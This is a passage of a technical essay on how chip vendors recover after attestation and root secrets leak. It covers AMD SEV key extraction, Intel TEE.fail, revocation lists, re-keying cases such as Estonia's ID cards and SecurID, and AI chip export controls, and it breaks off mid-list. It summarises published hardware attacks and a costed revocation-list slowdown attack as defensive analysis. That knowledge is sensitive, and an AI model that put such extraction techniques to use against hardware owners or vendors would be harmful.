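The linked chains also let a chip with an old bootloader compute keys that combine the old bootloader's version with the highest possible version of everything loaded after it. Buhren and Krachenfels do not count this as a vulnerability, because the certificate still lists the old bootloader. But a verifier that checked only the microcode number would accept the key, so verifiers have to compare each component's version with its own minimum.

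### AMD's endorsement keys, 2019 to 2026

AMD's first-generation EPYC processors (Naples) had no versioned keys. Each processor signed with a single chip endorsement key, which AMD's specification made valid for the processor's lifetime. In *Insecure Until Proven Updated*, Buhren, Werling and Seifert (2019) extracted the keys of three of these processors through a flaw in the security processor's firmware. As proof, they published a signature on their paper's title that anyone could check against AMD's certificates.

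AMD had already fixed the flaw, but Naples accepted any firmware that AMD had signed, so an attacker could reinstall the old version, extract the endorsement key and then update again. Updating did not change the key, and a customer could not tell whether a machine had ever run the vulnerable firmware. AMD told the researchers that it could use a fuse setting to retire the key that had signed the old firmware. The researchers examined ten firmware images from five board makers and found no sign that AMD had done so. Retiring the signing key would have stopped further extractions, but the endorsement keys already taken would have remained valid.

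A cloud company with one extracted key could pretend to offer SEV on machines that did not have it. Buhren and colleagues suggest a commercial motive: encrypted virtual machines prevent a host from saving memory by merging identical pages, so a company that faked SEV could charge for the protection and still save the memory. A dishonest administrator could also use the key to pose as a legitimate destination for a migrating virtual machine. The key did not have to come from the customer's host, so a customer on a sound, fully patched processor could lose data because a chip somewhere else had leaked its key.

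Buhren and colleagues proposed that the chip derive its endorsement key from both the root secret and the firmware versions, and that only the boot ROM have access to the root secret. AMD adopted a similar scheme in SEV-SNP, which arrived with its third server generation, Milan.

The new scheme protected the keys of updated chips from an attacker who exploited old firmware, but not from one who controlled the boot ROM. Buhren and Krachenfels gained that control in 2021 by disturbing the processor's supply voltage as it started. Their equipment cost about $40, and the attack worked on Zen 1, Zen 2 and Zen 3, every AMD design that then supported SEV. They could set the version number of the firmware that the ROM accepted, and chose 255. At that version the ROM passes on two values that are each one hash away from s(255). From these they could derive their Zen 3 processor's versioned keys for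 every combination of versions.

"One Glitch to Rule Them All" concludes that customers must consider SEV's remote attestation broken on all three processor generations it tested. AMD acknowledged the findings but issued no official statement. AMD's threat model for SEV excludes physical attacks, which limits the result somewhat. But an attacker needs physical access to only one SEV processor, and he can buy it himself and extract the key at home.

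In 2026 Shen and Qin removed the need for physical access on Milan. An attacker who controlled the host's software could run their own code on the security processor by reinstalling firmware with a flaw that AMD had announced in 2021. This alone gave the attacker only the key for the lowest bootloader version, as AMD's scheme intends. The chip also blocked software from reading the fuses that hold the root secret, but not from writing to them, and this gave Shen and Qin two independent ways to recover the secret.

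AMD's security notice *MilanLaunchy Firmware Loader* describes the first half of this attack as a legacy attack that AMD mitigated in 2021 and that is not possible on current firmware. This is true of a machine that stays on current firmware, but according to Shen and Qin, Milan's boot ROM cannot refuse the older bootloader. The patch therefore protects a chip's secret only from people who cannot rewrite the board's flash memory, and a cloud company can always rewrite it.

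When Shen and Qin reported the second half, AMD replied on 29 April 2026 that its internal expert saw no need for action, because the attacker first had to carry out the older attack. That is true, but the requirement offers little protection if the older attack remains possible for as long as the chip exists.

AMD has made changes that reduce the risk of extraction. Starting with a 2021 release, it stopped distributing Milan firmware in the encrypted form that the flaw relied on, and it raised the bootloader's security version. On Zen 4 and Zen 5, the chip also compares the decrypted firmware with a signed hash, which closes the first half of the attack. Shen and Qin experimented only on Milan, so they have not shown that newer processors leak the secret, or that AMD has write-protected the fuses on those processors.

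Both research groups suggest including a hash of the firmware in the key derivation, as DICE does. An attacker who got his own code to run would then receive keys derived from that code, which a verifier would reject. However, even a small update would require a new key. Including the hash would make the root secret harder to steal, but it would not help after a theft, because the attacker could combine the secret with the public hashes of genuine firmware to derive valid keys.

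Some cloud companies use a different signing key, which AMD lets them load into their processors. Shen and Qin note that this key has the same security guarantees as the versioned key, because the versioned key protects the channel through which the processor receives it. A leaked root secret would presumably undermine the loaded key too. If a company loads the same key into many machines, a leak from one could affect the others.

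### The claim about Intel's Gemini Lake chips

In August 2024, Mark Ermolov announced that he had read SGX's root provisioning key from a Celeron processor in the Gemini Lake family. According to heise online, he also considered the root sealing key compromised. Intel keeps no copy of the sealing key, which protects the data that programs seal on the chip.

Intel replied that the researcher had needed physical access to a discontinued chip and had used flaws that already had patches. This is a fair answer to anyone worried about current servers, but it is less reassuring for owners of affected chips, because a patch cannot make a key secret again once someone has read it.

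Ermolov probably could not use what he obtained, however. According to Lauverjat, in *Another Intel SGX Security Flaw?*, the fuses hold the two keys in encrypted form, and a wrapping key built into the processor's circuitry decrypts them. Ermolov did not get the wrapping key, and Lauverjat says that Ermolov and Intel agree on this. Lauverjat's company, Mithril Security, built a product on SGX and has an interest in a reassuring conclusion, but he draws on published analyses of Intel's patents and acknowledges the lasting damage.

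Intel cannot change the fuses, so it cannot replace encrypted keys that an attacker has already read. The secrecy of the root keys now depends entirely on the wrapping key, which is the same in every chip made from the same production mask. Someone who learned it could decrypt the root keys of every such chip whose fuses they had read. Extracting it from the circuitry would be far more expensive than reading fuses, and Lauverjat thinks a software flaw that reveals it is the more realistic danger. If that happened, he expects Intel would stop trusting the affected processors.

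Researchers have also extracted keys from newer Intel hardware without reaching the root secret. Shen and Qin describe TEE.fail, in which attackers physically probed a server's memory connections and extracted the certification key used for TDX attestation. Raising the security version would replace that key, but an attacker who still had the server and the probe could presumably extract the new one too.

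### Why no remote exchange can restore trust

Suppose an adversary has copied every secret in a chip. The vendor then fixes the flaw completely and wants to give the chip a new key over the network. There is a short argument that no protocol can do this.

Let S be the chip's whole state, consisting of its keys, code and counters. When a verifier sends the chip a message, the chip computes its answer from S, the messages so far and fresh random numbers. The adversary also has S, so he can run the same computation on his own computer with his own random numbers, and his answers will have exactly the same probability distribution as the chip's.

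The verifier therefore accepts the adversary with the same probability as the real chip. A stricter test lowers both probabilities equally, and the argument holds however many messages the two sides exchange.

The repaired chip could generate a new key pair, sign the public half with its old key and send it to the vendor. But the adversary also has the old key, so he can do the same with his own key pair, and the vendor cannot tell which request came from the chip. If the vendor instead sends a new secret encrypted under the old key, the adversary can decrypt it. The vendor may learn only that two parties are using the same identity, if it receives two requests where it expected one. An adversary who owns the chip can prevent this by leaving it unplugged and sending only his own request.

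The argument holds only if the adversary knows the chip's whole state and can answer in its place in time, and if the verifier sees only messages and never handles the chip. Each way of restoring trust makes at least one of these conditions false.

| Way of restoring trust | Assumption it removes | Result against an owner with outside computers |
|---|---|---|
| Spare secret that the break did not reach | He knows the whole state | Works until he extracts the spare |
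| Key exchange without interference | He can answer in the chip's place | Fails over a network he controls |
| New secret delivered by hand | The verifier sees only messages | Works if the vendor has also closed the flaw |
| Battery-backed, rewritable key | None on its own | Works only with delivery by hand |
| Proof of secure erasure | He has spare memory | Fails unless the vendor isolates the chip |
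| Gligor and Woo's software root of trust | He has spare memory and time | Fails unless the vendor isolates the machine |

### A spare secret or an undisturbed exchange

A vendor could put a second secret in each chip and use it only to authenticate a replacement for the first. This works only if the attack that exposed the first secret can't also expose the second. Milan has separate root secrets for its older and newer endorsement keys, but both are in the same bank of fuses, and Buhren and Krachenfels recovered both kinds of endorsement key with the same technique. The second secret would need different circuitry to protect it, and the chip would probably have to use it through a different route.

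*On Post-Compromise Security* (Cohn-Gordon, Cremers and Garratt, 2016) examines whether Alice can communicate securely with Bob after an attacker has compromised Bob's secrets, a closely related problem in messaging. If Bob's key was in a secure module, so the attacker could use it for a while but not copy it, Bob can recover once the attacker loses access. If the attacker did copy the key, recovery is still possible for protocols that carry secrets forward from one session to the next, provided at least one exchange takes place without the attacker's interference.

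A chip whose old keys have leaked can try to agree on a new secret with its vendor through a Diffie–Hellman exchange. The chip picks a random number x and sends g^x, and the vendor picks y and sends g^y, where g is a publicly known number and the arithmetic is done in a large finite group. Both can then compute g^(xy). An attacker who has the old keys but only listens sees g^x and g^y, and as far as anyone knows, he cannot work out g^(xy) from them. If he interferes, he can use the old keys to pose as the chip, send the vendor his own g^z, and share the secret with the vendor in the chip's place.

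If an intruder copied a bank server's keys but is no longer on the network, the bank has a real chance of recovery, because a remote exchange can give the server a secret that the intruder does not know. The bank cannot be sure that he has gone, so running the exchange over a direct cable would be safer. A hostile owner can always intercept the exchange, because every message between the vendor and the chip passes through equipment that he controls.

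### Delivering a new secret by hand

The vendor can rule out interference by taking possession of the chip. Manufacturers already do this once for each device. In *T-Edge* (Shen, Chen and colleagues, 2024), a design for chips that combine a processor with reprogrammable logic, a provisioning service handles every device before sale. The device generates a private key, burns it into permanent storage and outputs only the public half. The service then publishes a list matching serial numbers to public keys, which verifiers rely on.

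The service could in principle repeat the process after a leak. A technician would check that the chip was genuine and unmodified, have it generate a new key pair and publish the public key. The copied secret would not help an adversary, because the technician has the chip in hand and does not have to rely on a message to identify it.

Several practical obstacles to re-keying remain. If the key is in one-time fuses, as in T-Edge, the designers must have reserved unused fuses for a second key. The technician must also fix the flaw, or the owner could extract the new key as soon as he got the chip back. A flaw in the boot ROM may be impossible to fix, and a re-keyed Milan processor would presumably be as easy to break as before. Finally, somebody has to remove the chip from a working machine and send it in, which a hostile owner will do only if he loses something he values by refusing.

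Battery-backed memory solves the storage problem. Some reprogrammable chips can keep a key in a small memory that a battery on the board keeps powered, and the vendor can replace this key as often as it likes. Payment terminals and the security modules that banks use for their most important keys work in a similar way. Many of them also erase the key when their sensors detect that someone is opening the case, which can prevent a leak.

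The simulation argument still holds when the key can be rewritten, because a thief who has the old key can also read any new key sent over the network under its protection. The vendor still has to deliver the new key by hand, and also has to do so when a chip's battery fails, because the chip then loses its key. A bank could lose a working server to a flat battery, but a vendor that wants to keep control over hostile owners might welcome this, since a neglected chip would lose its key without the vendor having to act.

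### Proving that a chip has been wiped

Two further proposals need no device secret. They deal with malware that may be hiding in a machine, so they offer a clean starting point for a new key.

*Secure Code Update for Embedded Devices via Proofs of Secure Erasure* (Perito and Tsudik, 2010) describes a protocol for small devices such as wireless sensors. The verifier sends enough random data to fill all of the device's writable memory. The device must then return a checksum of all the data, computed with a key that arrives last so that the device cannot compute the checksum as the data comes in. Malware that keeps m bits of memory for itself cannot store m of the random bits, so it has to guess them and succeeds with probability 2^(−m). Malware hiding in 32 bytes would have a 1 in 2^256 chance.

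Filling a sensor's memory takes very little time. Filling a server's terabyte of memory over a 10-gigabit-per-second connection would take a little over 13 minutes, which is slow but feasible.

The guarantee fails if the device can get help from another computer, which could store the random data and compute the checksum while the malware stayed in place. The verifier therefore has to isolate the device during the test, for example in a shielded box. The proof also doesn't rule out copies of the old secret elsewhere, so even a clean device needs a new secret, sent through a channel that the thief cannot read.

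Gligor and Woo (2019), in *Establishing Software Root of Trust Unconditionally*, set a stricter test for ordinary computers. "Unconditionally" means the method needs no secrets, no trusted security chip and no limit on the adversary's computing power. A trusted verifier connected directly to the machine sends it random numbers. The machine must use them to evaluate a large polynomial that covers all its memory and registers, and return the right answer within a fixed time.

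The efficient way to evaluate a polynomial is Horner's rule, which replaces separate powers with repeated multiplication and addition:

c₀ + c₁x + c₂x² + c₃x³ = c₀ + x(c₁ + x(c₂ + x·c₃))

Gligor and Woo prove that only a program of this form minimizes both running time and memory use. Malware needs memory and instructions of its own, so it cannot fit alongside the calculation and still meet the deadline unless it guesses correctly, which is very unlikely.

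The proof covers what one machine of known design can do with its own memory. An owner could connect a faster or larger computer and use it to produce the answer on time. The adversary may use unlimited time and computing power to prepare his malware, but he may not add hardware during the test. The method is therefore valuable to someone checking his own computer for hidden malware, but of little use to a distant vendor who suspects the owner. It could help a vendor whose own staff were in the room and controlled every cable, but they could then also install the new key by hand.

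### Re-keying Estonia's identity cards

People in Estonia use a state identity card to sign documents, log in to public services and vote online. On 30 August 2017, researchers told the authorities about a flaw in the software that the cards' chips used to generate RSA keys. Anyone who had a card's public key could calculate the private key, at an estimated cost of up to about $40,000 for a key of the usual length. The flaw affected some 750,000 cards.

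The Estonian government announced the problem on 5 September. From late October, cardholders could replace their keys at a service point or at home with a card reader. The cards contained a sound implementation of elliptic-curve cryptography, so the update made each card generate new elliptic-curve keys. On the night of 3 November, 65 days after the first warning, Estonia suspended the certificates of about 760,000 cards. Cardholders who had not renewed could not use their cards electronically until they did, although the cards remained valid as physical identity documents. By the deadline at the end of March 2018, cardholders had renewed roughly half a million cards.

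Renewal from home is consistent with the simulation argument because the flaw exposed only the RSA keys. Each card had separate card-management secrets, shared with the issuer, that could protect the update. An attacker who had calculated somebody's signing key would not have known these secrets, and so would not have had the card's whole state. The cost of calculating each key also suggests that few, if any, attackers had done so, and Estonia knew of no misuse. The owners shared the government's interest in keeping the cards working and preventing anyone else from signing in their name.

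### Replacing 40 million tokens

SecurID tokens are small devices that display a new code every minute for people logging in to company networks. The token computes each code from the time and a secret seed, and the company's server computes the same code from its own copy of the seed. Anyone else with a copy can simulate the token by computing the same codes.

RSA, the manufacturer, also kept copies of the seeds. On 17 March 2011 it announced that intruders had stolen information about SecurID, without saying what. It later became clear that they had taken seeds. In May, attackers used the stolen information in an intrusion at the defence company Lockheed Martin. On 6 June, 81 days after its announcement, RSA offered to replace tokens, mainly for customers who used them to protect company networks and intellectual property. It offered monitoring for unusual transactions to customers that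 served many consumers, such as banks.

About 40 million tokens were in use. RSA's parent company, EMC, reported a cost of $66 million for that quarter, which would be less than $2 per token if RSA had replaced them all. RSA evidently relied on many customers to keep their old tokens, protected by a PIN that the thief would also need. RSA could not repair the tokens remotely because they are sealed and cannot receive a new seed. The leak came from the manufacturer's copies of the seeds, not from a defect in the tokens, and any vendor that keeps a record of its chips' root secrets runs the same risk.

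### Pay television and hostile owners

Estonia's cardholders and RSA's customers wanted the recovery to succeed, but pay-television companies had to deal with viewers who did not. A smart card in each subscriber's decoder supplied the keys that unscrambled the picture. Viewers had the card at home for as long as they liked, and there was a market for copies.

In 1994 Markus Kuhn, then a student in Germany, wrote a program that emulated the card of the British broadcaster BSkyB. A viewer could connect a PC to the decoder's card slot, and the decoder would accept the PC's answers. BSkyB responded by replacing the cards in roughly three million homes. In May it switched its signal to the new cards, and every copy of the old card stopped working on the same day. Pirates worked on the new cards as well, and BSkyB had to issue another set within about two years.

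On 21 January 2001, a week before the Super Bowl, the American broadcaster DirecTV completed a sequence of satellite instructions that permanently disabled cards altered by pirates. The instructions wrote to a part of the card's memory that cannot be erased. Estimates at the time put the number of disabled cards at perhaps 100,000. Viewers could have kept their cards out of the decoder, but then they could not have watched anything. DirecTV still went on to replace the card model, because its secrets were known and pirates could put them into other devices.

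Each swap worked for a while, even though the owners were adversaries. The broadcaster controlled a signal that viewers wanted and sent new cards only to people who paid, so it did not have to collect the old cards or persuade anyone to update them. It could afford to repeat the swap every few years because the secret was in a card that cost a few pounds, and viewers could keep the expensive decoder. A server processor with its root secret in fuses has no such removable part, so replacing the secret usually means replacing the processor.

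## Revoking device certificates and vendor signing keys

A vendor that cannot repair a chip or give it a new secret can still revoke the chip's key or certificate, declaring it no longer valid. Verifiers should then reject every signature made with that key, whether it comes from the chip or from a thief who copied the key.

Vendors usually announce revocations by publishing a certificate revocation list or by running a server that uses the Online Certificate Status Protocol (OCSP). A revocation list is a signed and dated file of the serial numbers of revoked certificates, which verifiers download from time to time. An OCSP server reports the status of one certificate at a time, on request. Intel publishes lists for its processors, and Nvidia runs an OCSP server for its GPUs.

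*Remote Credential Management with Mutual Attestation for Trusted Execution Environments* (Shepherd, Akram and Markantonakis, 2018) describes a protocol for ordering a chip to delete its key, but notes that a malicious device may ignore the order and go on using the key. In that case somebody has to report the device and take it out of service. So revocation depends mainly on people and machines outside the chip. Somebody has to notice the leak, verifiers have to obtain the updated revocation list, and they must be able to withhold something that the key's user needs.

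### TEE.fail

Intel had to revoke a key in November 2025, after Chuang, Seto and colleagues published an attack called *TEE.fail*. Their device sits between a server's memory and its processor and records the encrypted traffic. They built it from second-hand parts for under $1,000, while earlier work had put the cost of such equipment at around $170,000. They used it to extract the Provisioning Certification Key, which both SGX and TDX attestation depend on, from Intel servers with the verdict UpToDate. They could then sign reports for programs running with no protection.

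The researchers also attacked SEV-SNP on AMD's Zen 5 processors and extracted signing keys from software inside a protected virtual machine. This is serious for the customer but does not by itself let anyone forge AMD's attestation reports.

The weakness is in the circuitry that encrypts memory. If a server writes the same data to the same address twice, the encrypted result is the same, and an observer can learn from the repetition. SGX on consumer processors avoided this by mixing in a value that changed with every write. According to Chuang and colleagues, Intel gave up that protection when it raised the memory it could encrypt from 512 MB to 1 TB. Intel told them that microcode cannot change the encryption engine. *TEE Anchor* (2026), a proposal for dealing with such attacks, also concludes that a fix needs new hardware.

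Neither vendor treats this as a flaw it has to fix. Intel's announcement *TEE.fail* (2025), which covers fourth- and fifth-generation Xeon processors and Xeon 6, repeats that physical attacks of this type are out of scope. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) gives the same reason for planning no mitigation. TCB recovery would achieve little, since an attacker could extract each new key in the same way. For chips already sold, the remaining defenses are to control physical access and to revoke a chip's key after it leaks.

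For their demonstration, the researchers built a bot that produced fake attestations signed with a genuine Intel key. Intel added the key's certificate to its revocation list and asked verifiers to check that their copy of the list dated from after 2 pm Pacific time on 9 November, 12 days after the attack became public. Intel warned that the sample verification tool supplied with the bot would still accept the forgeries, because it used a saved copy of the older list.

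Any verifier that keeps an old revocation list has the same problem. It is worse if the verifier accepts the list from the machine it is checking, since an attacker who controls that machine can send an edition from before the revocation. Revocation lists normally state when the next edition is due. In Intel's case this limits the danger to a few weeks, but only if the verifier rejects lists past that date.

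### Leaks that nobody notices

Intel knew which key to revoke because the researchers did not try to hide it, as a thief would. Verifiers now check Intel attestation reports themselves, so Intel does not normally see forged ones and asks anyone who suspects that a key has been misused to contact it. If a thief forges only a few reports a year, for a service that has no reason to be suspicious, the stolen key may never be added to a revocation list.

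An attacker can also steal a key long before anyone has a reason to look for the theft. In *How to recover trust in Intel TDX platform*, a post on Intel's forum, Elod, who was evaluating the technology for his organisation, described an attacker who extracts a key while a machine is offline, perhaps months or years before its next owner installs it, and uses the key later. He gave second-hand processors as an example. He asked what recovery procedure Intel supports, and whether inspecting the machine and then locking it away would be enough. Locking it away prevents later extraction, but has no effect on a key that somebody has already copied.

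*Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, an essay by an employee of the blockchain company Ritual, describes a partial solution. A factory reset of SGX gives the platform a new identifier. If a verifier also demands a current statement from the operator about that identifier, forged reports under the old identity will fail. This is consistent with the argument that no remote exchange can restore trust in a fully copied chip, because the verifier relies on an operator with physical access to the machine. The operator would still have to keep later attackers from gaining physical access.

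### Lists of approved chips

A verifier can also keep a list of chips that somebody has vouched for, reject all others, and revoke a chip by deleting its entry. Shepherd and colleagues describe both this approach and the use of a list of bad credentials. If the verifier only lists bad credentials, a chip remains trusted until somebody discovers a theft.

After TEE.fail, users of these processors moved towards lists of approved machines or operators. Chuang and colleagues suggest accepting only processors known to be in physically secure places, and say that several blockchain projects are introducing this or a check on the machine's location. According to the Ritual employee's essay, every network that published a response either already required approval of operators or added it. Chuang and colleagues also extracted a private key from a Secret Network node and used it to obtain the network's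 master key, which other researchers had already obtained in 2022. Secret now admits machines in Microsoft's Azure cloud automatically, while other machines need manual approval or a vote.

Somebody has to check the machines on such a list. Intel has specified a Platform Ownership Endorsement, a statement signed by an operator that it controls the platform with a given identifier. When the essay appeared, Intel had not yet released the tools, and AMD had announced no equivalent. A separate project, Proof of Cloud, sends witnesses to confirm that a particular provider has particular hardware, which is hard to do for very large numbers of processors. *TEE Anchor* proposes that an organisation endorse its own machines.

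These endorsements cover only who controls the machine now, so somebody could still have copied its key before it reached the datacenter. Forgeries made with that key would carry the identity of an approved chip. An operator should therefore reset a machine before endorsing it, or buy processors whose history it knows. If the operator is the suspected attacker, its endorsement is useless and somebody else has to inspect the machine.

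### One key per chip, or one for many

Because each Intel processor's certification key is unique, Intel could revoke the bot's key without affecting other machines. A unique certificate also reduces privacy because it identifies the machine, so two services that compare records can tell they dealt with the same one.

Android's compatibility rules require phone makers to share each attestation key among enough phones that the key cannot identify an individual phone, and suggest batches of 100,000. If an attacker extracts the key from one phone in such a batch, revoking it also makes the other 99,999 fail attestation.

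Group signatures partly avoid this choice. Each device has its own private key, but a verifier checks all signatures with one group public key and cannot tell which member signed. Intel used one such scheme, EPID, for SGX. Shepherd and colleagues summarise two ways to revoke a member that the verifier cannot identify. The issuer can change the group's public key and let only the honest members update their credentials, so every honest device needs an update. Or it can give verifiers a list to check each signature against.

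Intel kept three revocation lists for EPID. One named entire groups, and another contained private keys that had leaked. The third listed signatures that Intel knew came from compromised devices whose keys it did not have. Every EPID signature contained a random value B and a value K = B^f, where f was part of the signer's private key. For each pair (B, K) on the third list, an honest processor had to prove that its own f did not produce K, without revealing f. The work grew in proportion to the length of the list.

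Van Schaik and colleagues measured about 5 milliseconds of extra work for the signer per entry, and 3 for the verifier. They then calculated what it would take to make SGX attestation unusable, which they defined as taking an hour:

3,600 seconds ÷ 0.005 seconds per entry = 720,000 entries

An attacker could buy 720,000 of the cheapest suitable processors, at $50 each, for $36 million, extract their keys, and get those keys onto the revocation list. The attack would cost less if the attacker spread a virus that extracted keys or paid volunteers to extract their own. The slowdown would affect only one group, but the researchers estimated that a group contained millions of machines. Intel's only remedy would have been to move those machines to a new group through BIOS updates, which take months to arrive.

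The one-hour figure was calculated for a hypothetical attack and depends on which list Intel used. If the attacker published the private keys, Intel could put them on the list of leaked keys, where each entry took the verifier only 0.4 milliseconds. By the same measurements, 720,000 entries would add about five minutes.

The estimate no longer applies to Intel's attestation, because Intel shut down the EPID service in April 2025. Under the present scheme, a verifier looks up one serial number, which takes almost the same time however long the list is. At roughly 40 bytes per entry, a list of 720,000 certificates would be about a 29 MB download. The problem could return in any new scheme that hides the signer's identity and makes the signer prove, for each entry in turn, that they are not the one revoked. Shepherd and colleagues describe a more compact method, by Lucks and colleagues, that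 fits about two million revoked credentials into 4 to 8 MB by accepting a small chance that the check gives a wrong result.

### How verifiers check an Nvidia GPU

An Nvidia GPU that supports attestation presents a chain of five certificates, and the verifier checks their status with Nvidia's OCSP server. According to NVIDIA's *API Documentation*, the server's signed response lists each as good, revoked or unknown. Revoking a certificate high in the chain would presumably exclude every GPU below it, while revoking the lowest would exclude a single device.

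The documentation's sample answer, about a certificate that signs reference measurements, is valid for 24 hours. Someone could save such an answer and present it again after the certificate is revoked, unless the verifier includes a random number in its question and requires the same number in the answer, as with attestation reports. NVIDIA's *GPU Claims*, which lists the contents of the attestation result, has an entry for whether the numbers matched. The sample command in the API documentation omits the random number, so a verifier that copied it could miss a revocation for up to a day, assuming that answers about device certificates are also valid for 24 hours.

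Nvidia can also put a certificate on hold, a form of revocation that it can lift. The attestation result then includes a warning. A hold could be useful while the company investigates a suspected leak, since a mistaken permanent revocation would leave an honest customer with an expensive GPU that nobody trusts.

When a GPU's certificate chain fails the revocation check, NVIDIA's *Attestation Troubleshooting Guide* advises users to stop using the device or software and get a replacement. The guide gives no procedure for issuing the GPU a new identity. Revoking the certificates that sign NVIDIA's reference measurements for drivers and firmware has milder consequences, because a customer whose driver version NVIDIA has revoked can switch to another version and keep the GPU.

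Checking whether an Nvidia GPU's certificate has been revoked requires a connection to Nvidia. Intel, whose Trust Authority service also verifies Nvidia GPUs, offers a verifier that customers can run locally, but it still gets certificate status from Nvidia. Nvidia's guide lists failure to reach the status server as a separate error from a revoked certificate, and the relying party has to decide how to handle that failure. If it accepts GPUs whose status it cannot check, an attacker who can block the connection can keep a revocation from taking effect.

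In one of the attacks in TEE.fail, Chuang and colleagues presented a genuine attestation from a GPU in another computer as their own, alongside a forged report for the processor. They passed both checks while running AI workloads without any protection. Checking certificate status would not have exposed the borrowed GPU attestation, because no Nvidia key had leaked, and revoking the GPU's certificate would only have blocked an uncompromised device. The key to revoke was the Intel one, and verifiers also needed a reliable way to tell whether the processor and the GPU were in the same machine.

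### Devices that only receive

A disc player may never connect to a server, and a satellite decoder may have no way to reply. Such devices cannot provide an attestation on request, but a publisher can still exclude them from new releases. The publisher encrypts each release under a fresh content key, then encrypts that key so that every device except the revoked ones can recover it.

The obvious method is to encrypt the content key separately for each unrevoked device. With a million devices, each release would need almost a million ciphertexts. In 2001 Dalit Naor, Moni Naor and Jeff Lotspiech published the subset-difference scheme, which needs far fewer. Van Schaik and colleagues found it in use on ultra-high-definition Blu-ray discs.

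The scheme arranges the devices as the leaves of a binary tree. For every pair of nodes where one is above the other, it defines a group containing all the devices under the upper node except those under the lower one. Each group has its own key. Each device stores starting values from which it can compute, using a one-way function, the keys of the groups it belongs to but no others. To revoke devices, the publisher divides the rest into as few groups as possible and encrypts the content key once for each group.

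If the publisher revokes device 3 out of eight, the other seven form one group, "everybody except 3", so one ciphertext is enough. If it revokes devices 1 and 3, it needs three groups: device 2, device 4, and devices 5 to 8.

Revoking r devices takes at most 2r − 1 ciphertexts, regardless of the total number of devices. The paths from the root to the revoked devices have at most r − 1 branching points. Below each branching point are two stretches of path, and each needs at most one ciphertext. The stretch from the root to the first branching point may need one more, which gives 2(r − 1) + 1 = 2r − 1.

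The table applies this to 1,048,576 (2^20) chips, 1,000 of them revoked. It assumes 16 bytes per ciphertext and leaves out the few bytes that identify each group. The middle row is a simpler scheme that can address only complete branches of the tree.

| Method | Keys stored in each chip | Ciphertexts per release | Size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate encryption for each chip | 1 | 1,047,576 | 16.8 MB |
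| Complete branches only | 21 | About 10,000 at most | 160 KB |
| Subset difference | 211 | 1,999 at most | 32 KB |

Keeping the message short requires the chip to store more keys, but 211 keys of 16 bytes each take up less than 4 KB. For a tree of depth d, the chip stores d(d + 1)/2 keys, plus one for use when no device is revoked. PowerDVD, the Blu-ray player for PCs, has 253 keys, which matches a depth of 22.

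The Blu-ray licensing body has revoked device keys sparingly. Van Schaik and colleagues compared the key data on different discs and found that the body had revoked nine ranges, 45 keys in all, between versions 61 and 70 of that data. It had revoked one more range, of 1,000 keys, by version 72 and nothing further up to version 76. Revocation cannot affect discs already pressed, so a revoked player can still play them.

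The scheme also cannot stop the owner of one unrevoked chip from recovering the content key and giving it to the owners of all the revoked ones. The publisher then has to work out which chip the key came from. For AI chips, a developer could use the same method to send new model weights to a million chips without receiving any message from them. But an owner with one unrevoked chip and a thousand revoked ones could decrypt the weights for all of them, unless the unrevoked chip never released the decrypted weights.

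### Stolen signing keys

If someone steals a vendor's firmware signing key, the chips themselves have to reject it, because they check the signatures. A revocation therefore has to reach every chip and take effect inside it.

In spring 2023 a ransomware group published files it had stolen from MSI, a Taiwanese maker of motherboards and laptops. Binarly, a firmware security company, found that the files included private keys for signing the firmware images of 57 products and Intel Boot Guard keys for more than 100 products. Boot Guard makes an Intel processor check the first part of the BIOS before running it. The computer maker, not Intel, generates the signing key and burns a hash of the public half into fuses before sale.

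MSI could replace the image-signing keys with an ordinary BIOS update, because the public keys that check the images are in flash memory, but it could not replace a key hash stored in fuses. Boot Guard allows recovery from some leaks. The key whose hash is in the fuses signs only a short manifest that names a second key, and the second key signs the rest. If only the second key leaks, the maker can issue a new manifest with a higher version number. The MSI files reportedly contained keys of both levels. Where the first key leaked, the machine will accept a BIOS signed by the thief for the rest of its working life.

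This removes one layer of protection, but an attacker still has to write to the flash chip, which requires physical access or another flaw. Where the maker also turned on Boot Guard's measuring mode, Intel's code records a hash of the BIOS before it runs, so a verifier that compares hashes could still detect the attacker's version.

Caliptra's designers anticipated such a leak. In its first generation, the hash in the fuses covers a list of four vendor keys. If the first key leaks, the vendor signs the next firmware with another and burns the fuse that retires the stolen one. This works only if the vendor still has unused keys and kept their private halves somewhere the thief did not reach, so it would not have protected MSI if all four keys had been on the same server.

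Some chips accept only firmware signed by both the vendor and the chip's owner. This protects an honest owner if the vendor's key is stolen, because the thief still lacks the owner's signature. A hostile owner can sign with his own key, so he needs only the stolen vendor key to run malicious firmware. He also has no reason to install the update that retires the stolen key, so his chip will keep accepting firmware signed with it, even if the chip has spare slots for replacement keys.

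A verifier can still reject firmware signed with a stolen vendor key on a DICE chip, because the chip's attestation key depends on a hash of the code. AMD's versioned keys would presumably not protect against this, since anyone who could sign firmware as AMD could also choose its version number.

Some machines also keep their own revocation list. Secure Boot on PCs stores a list of forbidden certificates and program hashes in the motherboard's flash memory, typically with room for 32 KB. According to the developers of shim, a Linux boot program, the update that followed the BootHole flaw in 2020 added three certificates and 150 hashes and used about 10 KB, a third of the space. The developers responded by giving their programs generation numbers, so that one short entry can forbid every version below a minimum. This works like an SVN, but the minimum is stored in flash memory, which a maker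 can rewrite without using up fuses. The owner can usually clear the list or switch Secure Boot off, so the protection lasts only as long as the owner keeps it on.

An attacker who steals the key a vendor uses to sign chip certificates can certify chips that do not exist. Revoking these certificates by serial number does not work because the attacker can always create more. The vendor has to revoke the signing key's own certificate, which also invalidates the certificates of all the genuine chips it signed.

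If a vendor's signing key is stolen, the secrets inside genuine chips are still safe, so the chips can stay in use with new certificates. A certificate is a public file, and the vendor can sign a new one without changing the hardware. To do this, it needs a trustworthy record, made before the theft, of which public keys belong to real chips, and a separate root key to certify the replacement signing key. If the thief also has the root key, every verifier needs a software update to replace its built-in copy of the old root public key.

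## How AI chip controls would recover from a break

The United States restricts exports of advanced AI chips to China, but smugglers still get some of them there. Researchers and think tanks have therefore proposed controls inside the chips, which would have to work against an owner who wants to escape them. Some controls make the chip report where it is or what it is computing. Others make it stop unless it receives a fresh lease, a signed permission to operate that expires. Others build in a fixed limit, for example on how fast the chip can exchange data with other chips. After a break, the type of control determines whether anyone outside the chip can still affect what it does.

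### Chips that report

Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence, a monitoring service for datacenter GPUs, is a reporting control that is already in use. NVIDIA first described it in December 2025 as an optional service with software that customers install themselves. According to a fuller description that NVIDIA published in May 2026, it checks a GPU as follows:

1. The owner installs a small program, the agent, on the server that contains the GPU.
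2. The agent asks the GPU for measurements of its firmware and settings, and the GPU signs them.
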